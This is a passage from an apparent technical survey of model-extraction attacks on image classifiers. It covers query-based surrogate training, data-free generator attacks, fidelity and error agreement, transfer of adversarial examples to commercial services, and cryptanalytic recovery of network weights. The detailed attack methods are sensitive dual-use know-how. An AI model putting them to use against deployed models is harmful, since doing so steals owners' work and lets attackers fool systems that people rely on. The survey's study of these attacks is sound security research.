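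Here $c$ is the target's label for $x$, $g_c(x)$ is the surrogate's probability for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. The derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs form its Jacobian matrix, which gives Jacobian-based dataset augmentation its name. The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 labelled inputs after six rounds.

The surrogate's output changes quickly in these directions, so Papernot and colleagues reasoned that it needs more labelled points there. Take the earlier example of a target $\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$ and a surrogate $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+3x_2)$, with a seed at $(0.3,0)$ that both label positive. A step of 0.1 against the gradient's sign leads to $(0.2,-0.1)$, where the surrogate's score is $-0.1$ and its label is negative. The target labels this point positive, so the query reveals that the surrogate's boundary is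 tilted. A step along the gradient's sign leads to $(0.4,0.1)$, which is farther from both boundaries. Both models label it positive, so querying it would not reveal the tilt.

The published rule takes the second kind of step whenever the surrogate already agrees with the target's label. Papernot and colleagues later reversed the sign of $\lambda$ at regular intervals, which raised agreement after nine rounds between a network and its surrogate on MNIST test images from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction had pushed pixels out of their allowed range. The two-feature example suggests that the reversed steps also helped by moving toward the surrogate's boundary.

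A variant of the method saved queries by extending only a random selection of inputs after the first few rounds. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400, and agreement after nine rounds was 82.90%. The method did worst against a decision tree, whose outputs change in jumps, and the network surrogate's agreement with it never exceeded 63%.

Attacks transferred even from surrogates that were poor copies of the target. The target hosted by MetaMind was 94.97% accurate, while the surrogate that started from the trackpad digits was 67.00% accurate. If the target was about as accurate on the test images as on the images MetaMind used to check it, the two models agreed on at most about 72% of the test images, because they must disagree wherever the target is right and the surrogate is wrong. Still, 78.72% of the images crafted on that surrogate fooled the target. The surrogate that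 started from 150 MNIST images was 81.20% accurate, so by the same reasoning its agreement with the target was at most about 86%. Its transfer rate was the 84.24% quoted earlier.

On a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. The surrogate's architecture mattered mainly in whether it included convolutional layers. On MNIST, surrogates without them had transfer rates of 43% to 54%, compared with 61% to 76% for those with them.

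They also attacked digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. With 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, 96.19% of the crafted images fooled the Amazon model and 88.94% fooled the Google one. Both models were about 92% accurate, and the researchers perturbed all 10,000 test images, so roughly eight percentage points of each figure come from images the models would have misclassified without any attack.

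These rates are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. The attacks used FGSM with changes of 0.3 per pixel, and as the changes grew, the MetaMind model classified more and more of the images as 4 or 8. Such a target may be easy to fool with adversarial examples made on almost any digit classifier, and the experiments had no control surrogate trained on true labels.

Better evidence comes from the gradients. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients on the MNIST test images and found that they matched most often near the centre, where the digits are. The match improved over the rounds of the attack, and surrogates matched the target on fewer pixels when their attacks transferred less well. Gradient alignment thus seems to grow as the attacker queries the target, but the surrogate was also becoming a better digit classifier, which might have improved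 the match without any copying.

Later researchers found that the method worked poorly on harder images. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) ran it for six rounds from 100 seeds and got a surrogate with 25.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 92.26%. Further rounds didn't help, as Juuti and colleagues had also found in *PRADA*, their study of query strategies. But the six rounds used only 6,400 queries, while Kariyappa and colleagues allowed their own attack 30 million. They also measured accuracy, which the older method was not designed to maximise.

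### Photographs from the same task

An attacker with access to photographs can send them to the target as queries, which works better the more closely they resemble the target's own data. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, queried a CIFAR-10 target that had 95.5% accuracy. With photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, the surrogate reached 93.5%. With house numbers it reached at most 66.6%, and with MNIST digits 37.2%. A target trained on house numbers was much easier to copy, and random noise alone was enough to train a surrogate with over 84% accuracy.

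Jagielski and colleagues reduced the number of queries by also training on images they never sent to the target. Their attacker had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels, queried the target on a few of them, and trained the surrogate with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method. MixMatch predicts labels for the remaining images and trains on those predictions too, using regularisation and altered copies of the images. The table compares MixMatch with ordinary training on the queried images alone. The target had 95.75% accuracy.

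| Queries | Fidelity, ordinary training | Fidelity, MixMatch | Accuracy, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.61% | 88.79% | 87.98% |
| 1,000 | 73.96% | 91.39% | 90.63% |
| 4,000 | 87.37% | 93.99% | 93.29% |

With 250 queries, MixMatch agreed with the target more often than ordinary training did with 4,000. On house numbers, 250 queries gave a fidelity of 96.38%, against 79.48% for ordinary training. However, the attacker in these experiments had the target's own training images, which is an unusual advantage.

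Starting from pretrained weights also reduces the number of queries needed. In the CIFAR-10 study by Oliynyk and colleagues, a SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch with 1,000 photographs reached 50.39% fidelity to a SimpleNet target. A ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights reached 81.31% with the same number of photographs.

Much of these surrogates' agreement with the target comes from learning the task. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They trained one large network on the target's probabilities for about 130,000 images and another on the true labels of the same images, then scored both on a looser measure that considers a model's five most likely classes. Using the target's probabilities instead of the true labels raised fidelity from 84.96% to 86.36%, and accuracy rose by almost as much, from 83.50% to 84.81%.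 With ten times as many images, the gains were 1.13 points in fidelity and 0.56 in accuracy. An attacker who had true labels for the images would therefore have obtained most of this agreement without querying the target.

### Why accurate surrogates correct the target

A surrogate can respond to one of the target's mistakes by repeating it, by correcting it, or by making a different mistake. Inputs that both models get right count towards both fidelity and accuracy, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

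$$\text{fidelity}-\text{accuracy}=\Pr[g\text{ repeats a mistake of }f]-\Pr[g\text{ corrects a mistake of }f].$$

In the MixMatch experiment with 250 queries, this difference was 0.81 points, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. Since the target was wrong on only 4.25% of test images, a difference of 0.81 points means that MixMatch's error agreement was between 19% and 60%. Repeated mistakes can therefore account for at most 2.5 of the 35 points by which MixMatch raised fidelity, and the rest came from inputs the target gets right.

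The target's 250 answers gave MixMatch few mistakes to learn from. At the target's test error rate, about eleven would have been wrong, and the number was probably lower because the target had been trained on these images. The surrogate inferred labels for the other images from patterns in the photographs, which tend to favour the true label. Even in a larger set of answers, the many correct ones on similar images outweigh each mistake.

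More queries can make this worse. Oliynyk and colleagues report results for a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch and its pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate, from which we can calculate a count out of the target's 639 mistakes at each query budget.

| Queries | Fidelity | Surrogate accuracy | Mistakes repeated | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.74% | 79.35% | 205 | 266 |
| 5,000 | 87.24% | 88.54% | 192 | 322 |
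| 10,000 | 90.51% | 91.91% | 200 | 340 |
| 20,000 | 92.39% | 94.73% | 166 | 400 |
| 45,000 | 93.50% | 96.67% | 135 | 452 |

Fidelity rose by 15 points while the number of the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeated fell by a third. An attacker tracking fidelity would have thought the surrogate was improving at every step, but it was getting worse at predicting the target's failures.

Error agreement didn't decline for the other two targets whose surrogates shared their architecture. When both models were SimpleNets trained from scratch, it rose from 28% at 1,000 queries to 43% at 10,000 and then levelled off. When both were pretrained ResNet-34s, it rose from 42% to 51%. The decline occurred only where the surrogate was pretrained and the target was not, which suggests that the pretrained features kept the surrogate from reproducing the target's errors. Each row describes a single surrogate,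 so some of the variation could be due to chance.

Any technique that improves a classifier's accuracy could have a similar effect, including regularisation, altered copies of the training images and better starting weights. Someone preparing adversarial examples therefore needs inputs on which the correct label doesn't predict the target's answer.

### Inputs made to provoke disagreement

Generated images that show no recognizable object meet this requirement. They have no true label, so the surrogate can't do well by learning the task and has to learn what the target does.

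In data-free extraction, a second network called a generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images. The attacker trains it to find images on which the two models disagree, while he trains the surrogate to remove the disagreement:

$$\min_{g}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z)),\,g(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the surrogate's output is from the target's. Once the surrogate matches the target on one kind of image, producing more of that kind doesn't increase the loss, so the generator shifts to other kinds.

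Training the surrogate takes one query per image. Training the generator is more expensive because the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if the image changed, and this depends on the target's gradient. Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues both estimate it by moving the image a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$ and querying again. With $d$ input values and $m$ random directions of length one, the estimate is

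$$\widehat{\nabla}_x\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{d\,\big[\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)\big]}{\epsilon}\,u_i.$$

The attacker only has to probe the image's few thousand values, even though the generator may have millions of weights, because he can backpropagate the resulting gradient estimate through the generator on his own machine.

Each generator step on one image takes $m+1$ queries. The MAZE attack of Kariyappa and colleagues uses batches of 128 images, ten directions ($m=10$), and five surrogate steps per generator step, for a total of $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries per iteration. The default budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 iterations. MAZE also retrains the surrogate on old queries so that it continues to match the target on them. This requires no extra queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

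Truong and colleagues found that very rough gradient estimates were good enough. Using a single direction per estimate left 71% of the queries for training the surrogate, compared with 31% for ten directions, and cut the queries needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20 million to 10 million. When they randomly reversed half of the estimates, accuracy never rose above 20%, so the estimates must at least have the right sign. As a check, Kariyappa and colleagues gave the generator the target's true gradients. This improved accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets, but the difference was negligible at 30 million queries.

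| Attack | Target's task | Queries | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | House numbers | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| MAZE | House numbers | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| MAZE | Fashion-MNIST | 30 million | 91.04% | 82.9% |

The results depend heavily on implementation details. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, 400 times the number of images in the training set, their surrogate reached only 45.6%.

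Truong and colleagues define the attacker's goal as matching the target's labels on the target's own kind of data, which is fidelity. But both papers measure their surrogates by accuracy, so their results don't show whether seeking inputs on which the surrogate and target disagree led the surrogate to repeat more of the target's mistakes.

### Smaller budgets

Much of the later work tries to avoid estimating gradients. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes methods that change the generator's objective so that it no longer depends on the target's gradient. One of these methods, DFMS-HL, also extended the attack to hard labels. It trains its generator to imitate pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, which the 2023 paper argues is no longer strictly data-free.

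*CaBaGe* (2024) uses several generators, keeps the classes balanced when it retrains on old queries, and sends only selected images to the target. With limited query budgets, it outperformed two earlier methods on seven datasets, with accuracy gains of 11.10% on CIFAR-100 and 26.23% on a subset of ImageNet. With a larger budget and soft labels, its surrogate of a CIFAR-100 target reached 75.96% accuracy, compared with 77.52% for the target.

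By 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues had reported attacks that used no real photographs and only 1,000 to 45,000 hard-label queries. The fidelity of a ResNet-18 surrogate to their SimpleNet target rose from 65.86% with 1,000 generated images to 78.78% with 45,000. The attacks needed so few queries largely because they drew on outside data. Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a vast collection of pictures, made the images, and the surrogate started from ImageNet weights. Because the attacker never trains a generator against the target, the attack needs millions fewer queries, but it doesn't search for images on which the surrogate and target disagree. More images didn't always increase fidelity. Against the pretrained ResNet-34, it was 72.14% with 5,000 images and 69.16% with 20,000.

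### What probabilities add

As the distillation experiments suggested, soft labels give some idea of how close an input is to the decision boundary. If the target gives a photograph of a horse a probability of 0.55 for "horse" and 0.43 for "frog", the attacker learns that a small change might make the target answer "frog". A hard label would show only the correct answer, "horse". A surrogate trained on probabilities can therefore learn about the target's weaknesses even from inputs that the target gets right.

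Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every paper that compared the two kinds of answer found that probabilities produced better surrogates. The attacker may not need every probability. In the ImageNet attack by Jagielski and colleagues, a target that returned only its five highest probabilities out of 1,000 was about as easy to copy as one that returned all of them. The large network trained on 130,000 images scored 86.67% on the looser fidelity measure with five probabilities and 86.36% with all of them.

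The form in which the surrogate receives the answers also matters. Truong and colleagues wanted to match the target's logits $v_i$ instead of its probabilities $p_i$. Taking logarithms almost recovers them:

$$\log p_i = v_i-\log\sum_j e^{v_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so subtracting the average of the $\log p_i$ removes it and leaves each logit minus the average logit. In the three networks they checked, the average logit was almost exactly zero, and the recovered logits were off by about 0.00002 or less. Their CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 88.1% with this correction and 73.2% without it. They also compared two measures of disagreement. The sum of absolute differences between logits gave 88.1%, and the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence between probabilities gave 76.7%, apparently because its gradients shrink as the two models become similar.

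All of this relies on probabilities that the target's owner hasn't rounded or perturbed. Most of these comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show how much soft labels increase agreement on errors.

### Matching gradients

Attacks transfer when the two models' gradients line up, so an attacker might train for that directly. He could add a penalty for gradient differences to the usual loss, with a weight $\mu$:

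$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),g(x)\big)+\mu\,\big\|\nabla_x L_f(x,y)-\nabla_x L_g(x,y)\big\|_2^2.$$

Few interfaces return gradients. Of the 44 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, one assumes a target that returns gradients, and four assume a target that explains its answers, for instance by marking the pixels that influenced them. Jagielski and colleagues describe a gradient-based attack that recovers the weights of a network with one hidden layer, which Milli and colleagues devised but did not put into practice.

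An attacker can estimate the target's gradients from its output probabilities, but this takes many queries. If he probes $m$ random perpendicular directions in a $d$-dimensional input space, his estimate typically has an alignment of $\sqrt{m/d}$ with the true gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one direction gives an alignment of about 0.02, and reaching 0.5 takes 768 directions. Doing this for 50,000 images would take more than 38 million queries, which is in the same range as the generator attacks.

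Ordinary training on pairs of nearby inputs is a less demanding way to use the same information. If a surrogate matches the target's probabilities at an image and at a slightly shifted copy, it also matches the slope between them. This training therefore gradually matches the surrogate's gradients to the target's in the directions that the attacker probes.

Copying the target's gradients exactly can even make a surrogate's attacks less successful. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST target on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 per pixel and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Attacks crafted on the target itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while attacks crafted on a surrogate succeeded 38.54% of the time. The training had flattened the target's gradients near the images without removing the nearby mistakes, so the target's own gradients were of little use for finding them.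 The surrogate had learned the target's labels without also learning its flattened gradients. When the researchers trained the target with changes of 0.3, surrogate attacks of the same size succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

### Matching individual neurons

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, argue that most attacks train the surrogate to learn a task when they should train it to learn a model. Their three-part method, MEBooster, changes how the surrogate starts and finishes training, and an attacker can add it to an existing attack.

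It begins by estimating the target's first layer of weights, $W_1$, from its answers to specially designed inputs. For inputs drawn from standard Gaussian noise, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,x^\top\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x)\big]=A\,W_1.$$

The left side equals the target's average gradient, and the attacker can compute it from queries alone. By the chain rule, that gradient is a mixture of the first layer's weights in unknown proportions $A$. Another algorithm tries to separate the mixture into individual neurons, and the attacker uses the results as the surrogate's starting weights. For convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, Xiao and colleagues send images that are blank except for filter-sized patches in the corners.

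The second part makes each surrogate layer five times as wide as the target's, so that more of the surrogate's neurons start close to one of the target's. After the usual attack, the third part trains the surrogate further on all the queries together, including the early ones, which it may no longer fit as well.

Xiao and colleagues applied MEBooster to MAZE, the attack by Truong and colleagues, and ActiveThief, which selects natural images from a pool. Their CIFAR-10 target was 90.13% accurate. The first two attacks, which use generators, had 50 million queries each, and ActiveThief had a pool of 50,000 small ImageNet images. Xiao and colleagues measured transfer using FGSM with changes of 0.03 per pixel. The ranges for error agreement follow from the published accuracies and fidelities if all the figures come from the same test images.

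| Attack | Fidelity | Error agreement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief | 83.54% | 14–57% | 39.35% |
| ActiveThief with MEBooster | 87.86% | 14–57% | 47.20% |
| MAZE | 68.82% | 13–56% | 69.72% |
| MAZE with MEBooster | 82.54% | 19–59% | 96.00% |
| Truong and colleagues | 91.35% | 42–71% | 85.40% |
| Truong and colleagues with MEBooster | 98.99% | 90–95% | 99.72% |

The last surrogate repeated at least 90% of the target's mistakes, far more than the surrogates that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on photographs. Its accuracy was also 90.13%, so it gained nothing by correcting the target's mistakes. This is the clearest sign among these experiments that a trained surrogate can copy mistakes on a large scale, even though randomness in training limits how closely learned copies usually agree. MAZE also searches for disagreement, but its surrogates were much less faithful, so searching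 for disagreement isn't enough by itself.

The surrogate trained using ActiveThief with MEBooster agreed with the target on more photographs than the one trained using MAZE with MEBooster, but its adversarial examples transferred only half as often. A possible reason is that MAZE queried the target with inputs far from any photograph, and adversarial perturbations may also produce such inputs.

Most of the improvement from Xiao and colleagues' method came from widening the surrogate, although they present the method as matching neurons. In the attack by Truong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, widening the surrogate raised fidelity from 91.35% to 97.92%, while the estimated starting weights alone raised it to 91.72%. Those estimates were 6% closer to the target's weights than random ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the estimates were 16% closer and helped more, raising fidelity from 58.63% to 76.42%, but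 widening alone raised it to 92.66%.

The attacker in these experiments receives full probabilities and knows roughly what kind of network the target is. Guessing the architecture wrong made little difference on CIFAR-10, where fidelity with MEBooster was still 98.82%, but lowered fidelity on Fashion-MNIST from 94.32% to 82.38%. MEBooster also increased the computing time of the CIFAR-10 attack from about 3 hours to 43. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the 50 million queries would cost $25,000.

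## How close a copy can come to the target

The most faithful surrogate that Xiao and colleagues trained agreed with its target on 98.99% of test images, after 50 million queries. Most trained surrogates do much worse. Jagielski and colleagues argue that training alone cannot close the gap, so they also tried calculating the target's weights from its outputs.

### Why trained copies stop short

A network's final weights depend on its random starting weights, the order in which it sees the training images, and small rounding differences between runs on the same graphics processor. An attacker usually knows none of these. To measure their effect, Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the exact training set and settings of a Fashion-MNIST target. They trained surrogates on the target's labels, matching the target's starting weights, its image order, both or neither, and ran each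 version ten times.

| Inputs | Nothing matched | Starting weights matched | Image order matched | Both matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Uniform noise | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Matching both random choices in training raised agreement by 0.3 points on test images, 6.5 points on adversarial examples and 5.5 points on noise. These choices therefore matter most on inputs unlike the training data, and fidelity on test images doesn't measure their effect there.

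A gap remains even when both match, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to rounding on the processor. Differences in training labels may also contribute. The surrogates learned from labels the target assigned, so if the target misclassified some of its own training images, the surrogates learned different labels for those images than the target had.

This experiment made its adversarial examples on the target, using FGSM steps of 25/255 per pixel. The 67.1% figure is how often a copy gives the target's label on inputs chosen to mislead the target. An attacker has to make the examples on the copy, and the rate at which those transfer to the target could be higher or lower.

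The disagreements were concentrated on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class. By the two best measures of typicality, nearly all of 90 trained models gave the same label to each image in the more typical half. The target labeled about 90% of the test images correctly, so a copy with 93.4% fidelity must have repeated at least a third of the target's mistakes.

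They conclude that even an attacker with the target's training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity, but this limit applies only to one training setup. In preliminary experiments on the same dataset, they raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% by also matching the target's gradients, which few interfaces return. Xiao and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST surrogate reached 94.32% without gradients.

A lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap, since these surrogates had the same architecture as the target. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that students often fail to match their teachers even when they are large enough to do so.

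### Starting from the same weights

A short calculation suggests that a shared starting point ought to help. Suppose that target and surrogate both start from weights $\theta_0$, and that training has moved the target by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The target's outputs then differ from the surrogate's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the surrogate takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta$, and the part of this movement that points towards the target is proportional to

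$$\eta\,\Delta^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta=\eta\,\|J(x)\Delta\|_2^2\ge 0.$$

This holds for any input $x$, even random noise. A small enough step therefore never takes the surrogate's weights further from the target's, and it brings them closer whenever the two models' outputs differ. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Subliminal Learning*. If the two networks start from different weights, the same step may reduce the difference in outputs without bringing the weights closer.

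Little of this may remain after a full training run. On Fashion-MNIST, surrogates that shared only the target's starting weights agreed with it no more often than surrogates that shared nothing. The calculation covers small steps near $\theta_0$, but over many passes through the data, a different image order can lead two networks to different weights.

An attacker wouldn't normally know the target's random starting weights, but many image classifiers start from public pretrained weights, which the attacker could use too. This may partly explain why the two pretrained networks in the CIFAR-10 study by Oliynyk and colleagues shared the largest proportion of mistakes, though the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect.

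### Networks that are hard to copy in principle

Some networks would defeat any attacker who relies on queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct one that outputs zero everywhere except in a tiny box. For each of $k$ input features, three ReLU units produce a tent-shaped bump $T_i(x_i)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within a narrow interval. The output is

$$f(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}T_i(x_i)-(k-1)\Big).$$

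This is positive only if all $k$ features lie inside their intervals, because if any bump is zero, the sum is at most $k-1$. If each feature can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them. With ten features and 256 values each, the attacker may need about $10^{24}$ queries, even if the target returns its raw outputs.

This result concerns functional equivalence. The network is hard to copy exactly but very easy to copy with high fidelity, since a copy that always answered zero would agree with it on nearly every input. An owner could still hide something important in the box, the small region where the network's output is not zero.

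Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case. An attacker therefore can't count on verifying that a copy is perfect, and in practice measures how often the two networks agree on a sample of inputs.

A third result, which they take from Das and colleagues, concerns the fidelity of copies made by learning methods that use only noisy averages over their data, such as ordinary gradient descent. The number of samples these methods need to learn a random network of depth $h$ grows exponentially with $h$. Trained networks are not random, and the surrogates in the previous section show that gradient descent can copy many of them fairly well. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who measures exactly how the output changes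 at individual points.

### Many copies with nearly the same fidelity

When the queries don't determine a unique copy, the attacker gets one of many. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how much these copies differ from one another. They extracted one surrogate $g$ per task and attack, then made thousands of variants of it by dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's units. They used two measures to compare a set $S$ of variants with the reference model on $n$ test inputs:

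$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne g(x_i)],\qquad \text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne g(x_i)].$$

Discrepancy is the share of inputs on which the most deviant variant disagrees with the reference. Ambiguity is the share on which at least one variant disagrees. The table gives results for three prediction tasks based on US census data, with 5,000 variants at each dropout rate. Its ambiguity and discrepancy figures are for dropout rates of up to 3%.

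| Task | Fidelity to the target | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | about 94% or more | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Moving home | above 94% | 40–100% | close to 0% |

The pattern was similar for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Fidelity stayed near 96% and discrepancy stayed below 4.35%, while ambiguity rose from about 30% to more than 70%. For a language model that classified the sentiment of financial news, fidelity was between 92% and 95%, and ambiguity was already 32% at a dropout rate of 3%.

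The high ambiguity figures depend heavily on the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its answer on a given input, at least one would do so 99.3% of the time. This is probably why ambiguity reached 100% on the moving task even though no variant differed much from the reference. An attacker uses one copy, or a few, so discrepancy is a more useful measure for him. On the income task, two copies that look equally good could disagree on a tenth of people.

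Baltz and colleagues note that dropout only produces variants close to one surrogate, so retraining from scratch might produce more varied copies. They didn't measure whether adversarial examples made on different variants transfer equally well. Transfer could differ a lot even between high-fidelity copies, since the Fashion-MNIST copies disagreed much more on adversarial examples than on test images.

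### Calculating the weights of a small network

Calculating the weights directly avoids the randomness of training. Jagielski and colleagues did this for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which researchers also call two-layer networks because they have two layers of weights. For a single output, such a network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

where hidden unit $i$ has weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, and $a_i$ is its weight in the output. The attacker can send any input he likes and sees the logits as 64-bit numbers. The attack has four steps.

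A critical point is an input at which one hidden unit is about to switch on or off, so that $w_i\cdot x+b_i=0$. The attacker looks for these points along a straight line through the input space. The output changes at a constant rate along this line until a unit switches, and then the rate changes. He measures the output and its slope at both ends of an interval, extends a straight line from each end, and queries the input where the two lines cross. If the output matches the value at the crossing, that input is the interval's only critical point. Otherwise the interval contains several, and he tries shorter intervals.

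**Weight ratios.** For example, the network $f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x_1-4x_2+1)$ has one hidden unit and a critical point at $(0.5,0.5)$. Moving through this point changes the slope by 6 along $x_1$ and by 12 along $x_2$, so the weight on $x_2$ is twice as large in absolute value as the weight on $x_1$. To find out whether the weights have the same sign, the attacker moves along both features at once. The slope would change by $6+12=18$ if the signs matched, but it changes by 6, so the signs are opposite. The weights are therefore proportional to $(1,-2)$, and the critical point gives the matching bias of 0.5. The attacker doesn't need their absolute size, because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the network's answers.

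**Signs.** The weights could also be proportional to $(-1,2)$, with a bias of $-0.5$. Since $\max(0,-z)=\max(0,z)-z$, both versions produce the same change of slope and differ only by a linear term that the rest of the network could supply. The attacker therefore has to find out which side of the critical point the unit is active on. He looks for an input at which every hidden unit receives zero, which exists when there are more input features than hidden units. He then moves from that input in a direction that affects only one unit. The output changes only if he moves towards that unit's active side.

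Once the attacker knows the hidden units, he can calculate their values for any input. The output is a weighted sum of these values, so he finds the last layer's weights by solving linear equations, and he can reuse the answers he already has from the model.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of input features times the number of hidden units, which is roughly the number of weights. No attack could reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The table shows the results on MNIST, with fidelity measured on the 10,000 test images.

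| Parameters in the target | Queries | Fidelity, direct calculation | Fidelity, with learned corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% | |
| 25,000 | 300,000 | 100% | |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2.4 million | | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 4.8 million | | 99.31% |

About one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong. One wrong weight would do little harm by itself, but the attacker uses the weights to calculate the unit's bias, and a wrong bias affects the unit's value on every input. Larger networks need more measurements, so they have more of these errors. To correct them, Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered first-layer weights fixed and used gradient descent to learn small adjustments to the biases, along with the whole last layer. Training works much better here than in an ordinary attack because the earlier steps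 have already recovered most of the weights.

### Copying every mistake

A copy with 100% fidelity repeats all of the target's mistakes. The smallest MNIST target was 94.3% accurate, so its copy reproduced about 570 errors on the test set. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer are bad at recognising photographs, so the CIFAR-10 targets made more mistakes for a copy to repeat. The extracted copies of CIFAR-10 targets with up to 196,000 parameters agreed with them on every test image. The target of that size was right on only 40.3% of the images, so its copy gives the same wrong label on nearly 6,000 photographs. In the study by Oliynyk and colleagues, trained surrogates with the same architecture as their targets repeated between a fifth and a half of a few hundred mistakes.

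Jagielski and colleagues then made adversarial examples on the extracted networks, using 20 steps of PGD with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. All of them transferred to the targets, even those for the MNIST target with 400,000 parameters, whose copy had a fidelity of 99.31%.

This result is what the lower bound on transfer predicts when the two models hardly ever disagree. It is less informative than it looks because Jagielski and colleagues don't report a control, namely how often examples made on an independently trained network of the same size fooled these targets. They also don't say whether they excluded images that the targets already misclassified, which made up more than half of the CIFAR-10 test set. The main reason to expect perfect transfer is that the two models' weights are nearly identical, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect their predictions.

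### Deeper networks

More hidden layers create three problems for the attacker. He doesn't know which layer contains the unit that caused a change of slope. He can choose what enters the first layer, but he can influence later layers only through the earlier ones. Small errors in his estimates of the first layer's weights distort every measurement he makes on the second.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats a network like a cipher, which also alternates linear and nonlinear steps. The attack recovers one layer at a time. Once attackers know the first layer, they can calculate the inputs to the second and recover it the same way. For each unit, they recover a signature, which is the unit's weights up to a common factor, and then the sign of that factor.

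*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of this attack. It recovered a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters in about 3 million queries, and a network with three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters in about 230,000. The largest network it recovered with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 parameters. The attacker needed raw outputs from a network that computed with high precision. Finding the signs took exponential time because the attacker had to try every combination for a layer, and a layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ combinations.

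*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, removed that obstacle. In one of its methods, the attacker moves the input slightly from a unit's critical point, once to raise the unit's value and once to lower it by the same amount. The output usually changes more on the active side, because it reflects the unit's own change as well as its neighbours'. The attacker repeats this at many critical points and takes a majority vote. The method recovered signs in a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 units, or about 1.2 million parameters. The experiment wasn't a complete attack, because it started from signatures that were already correct.

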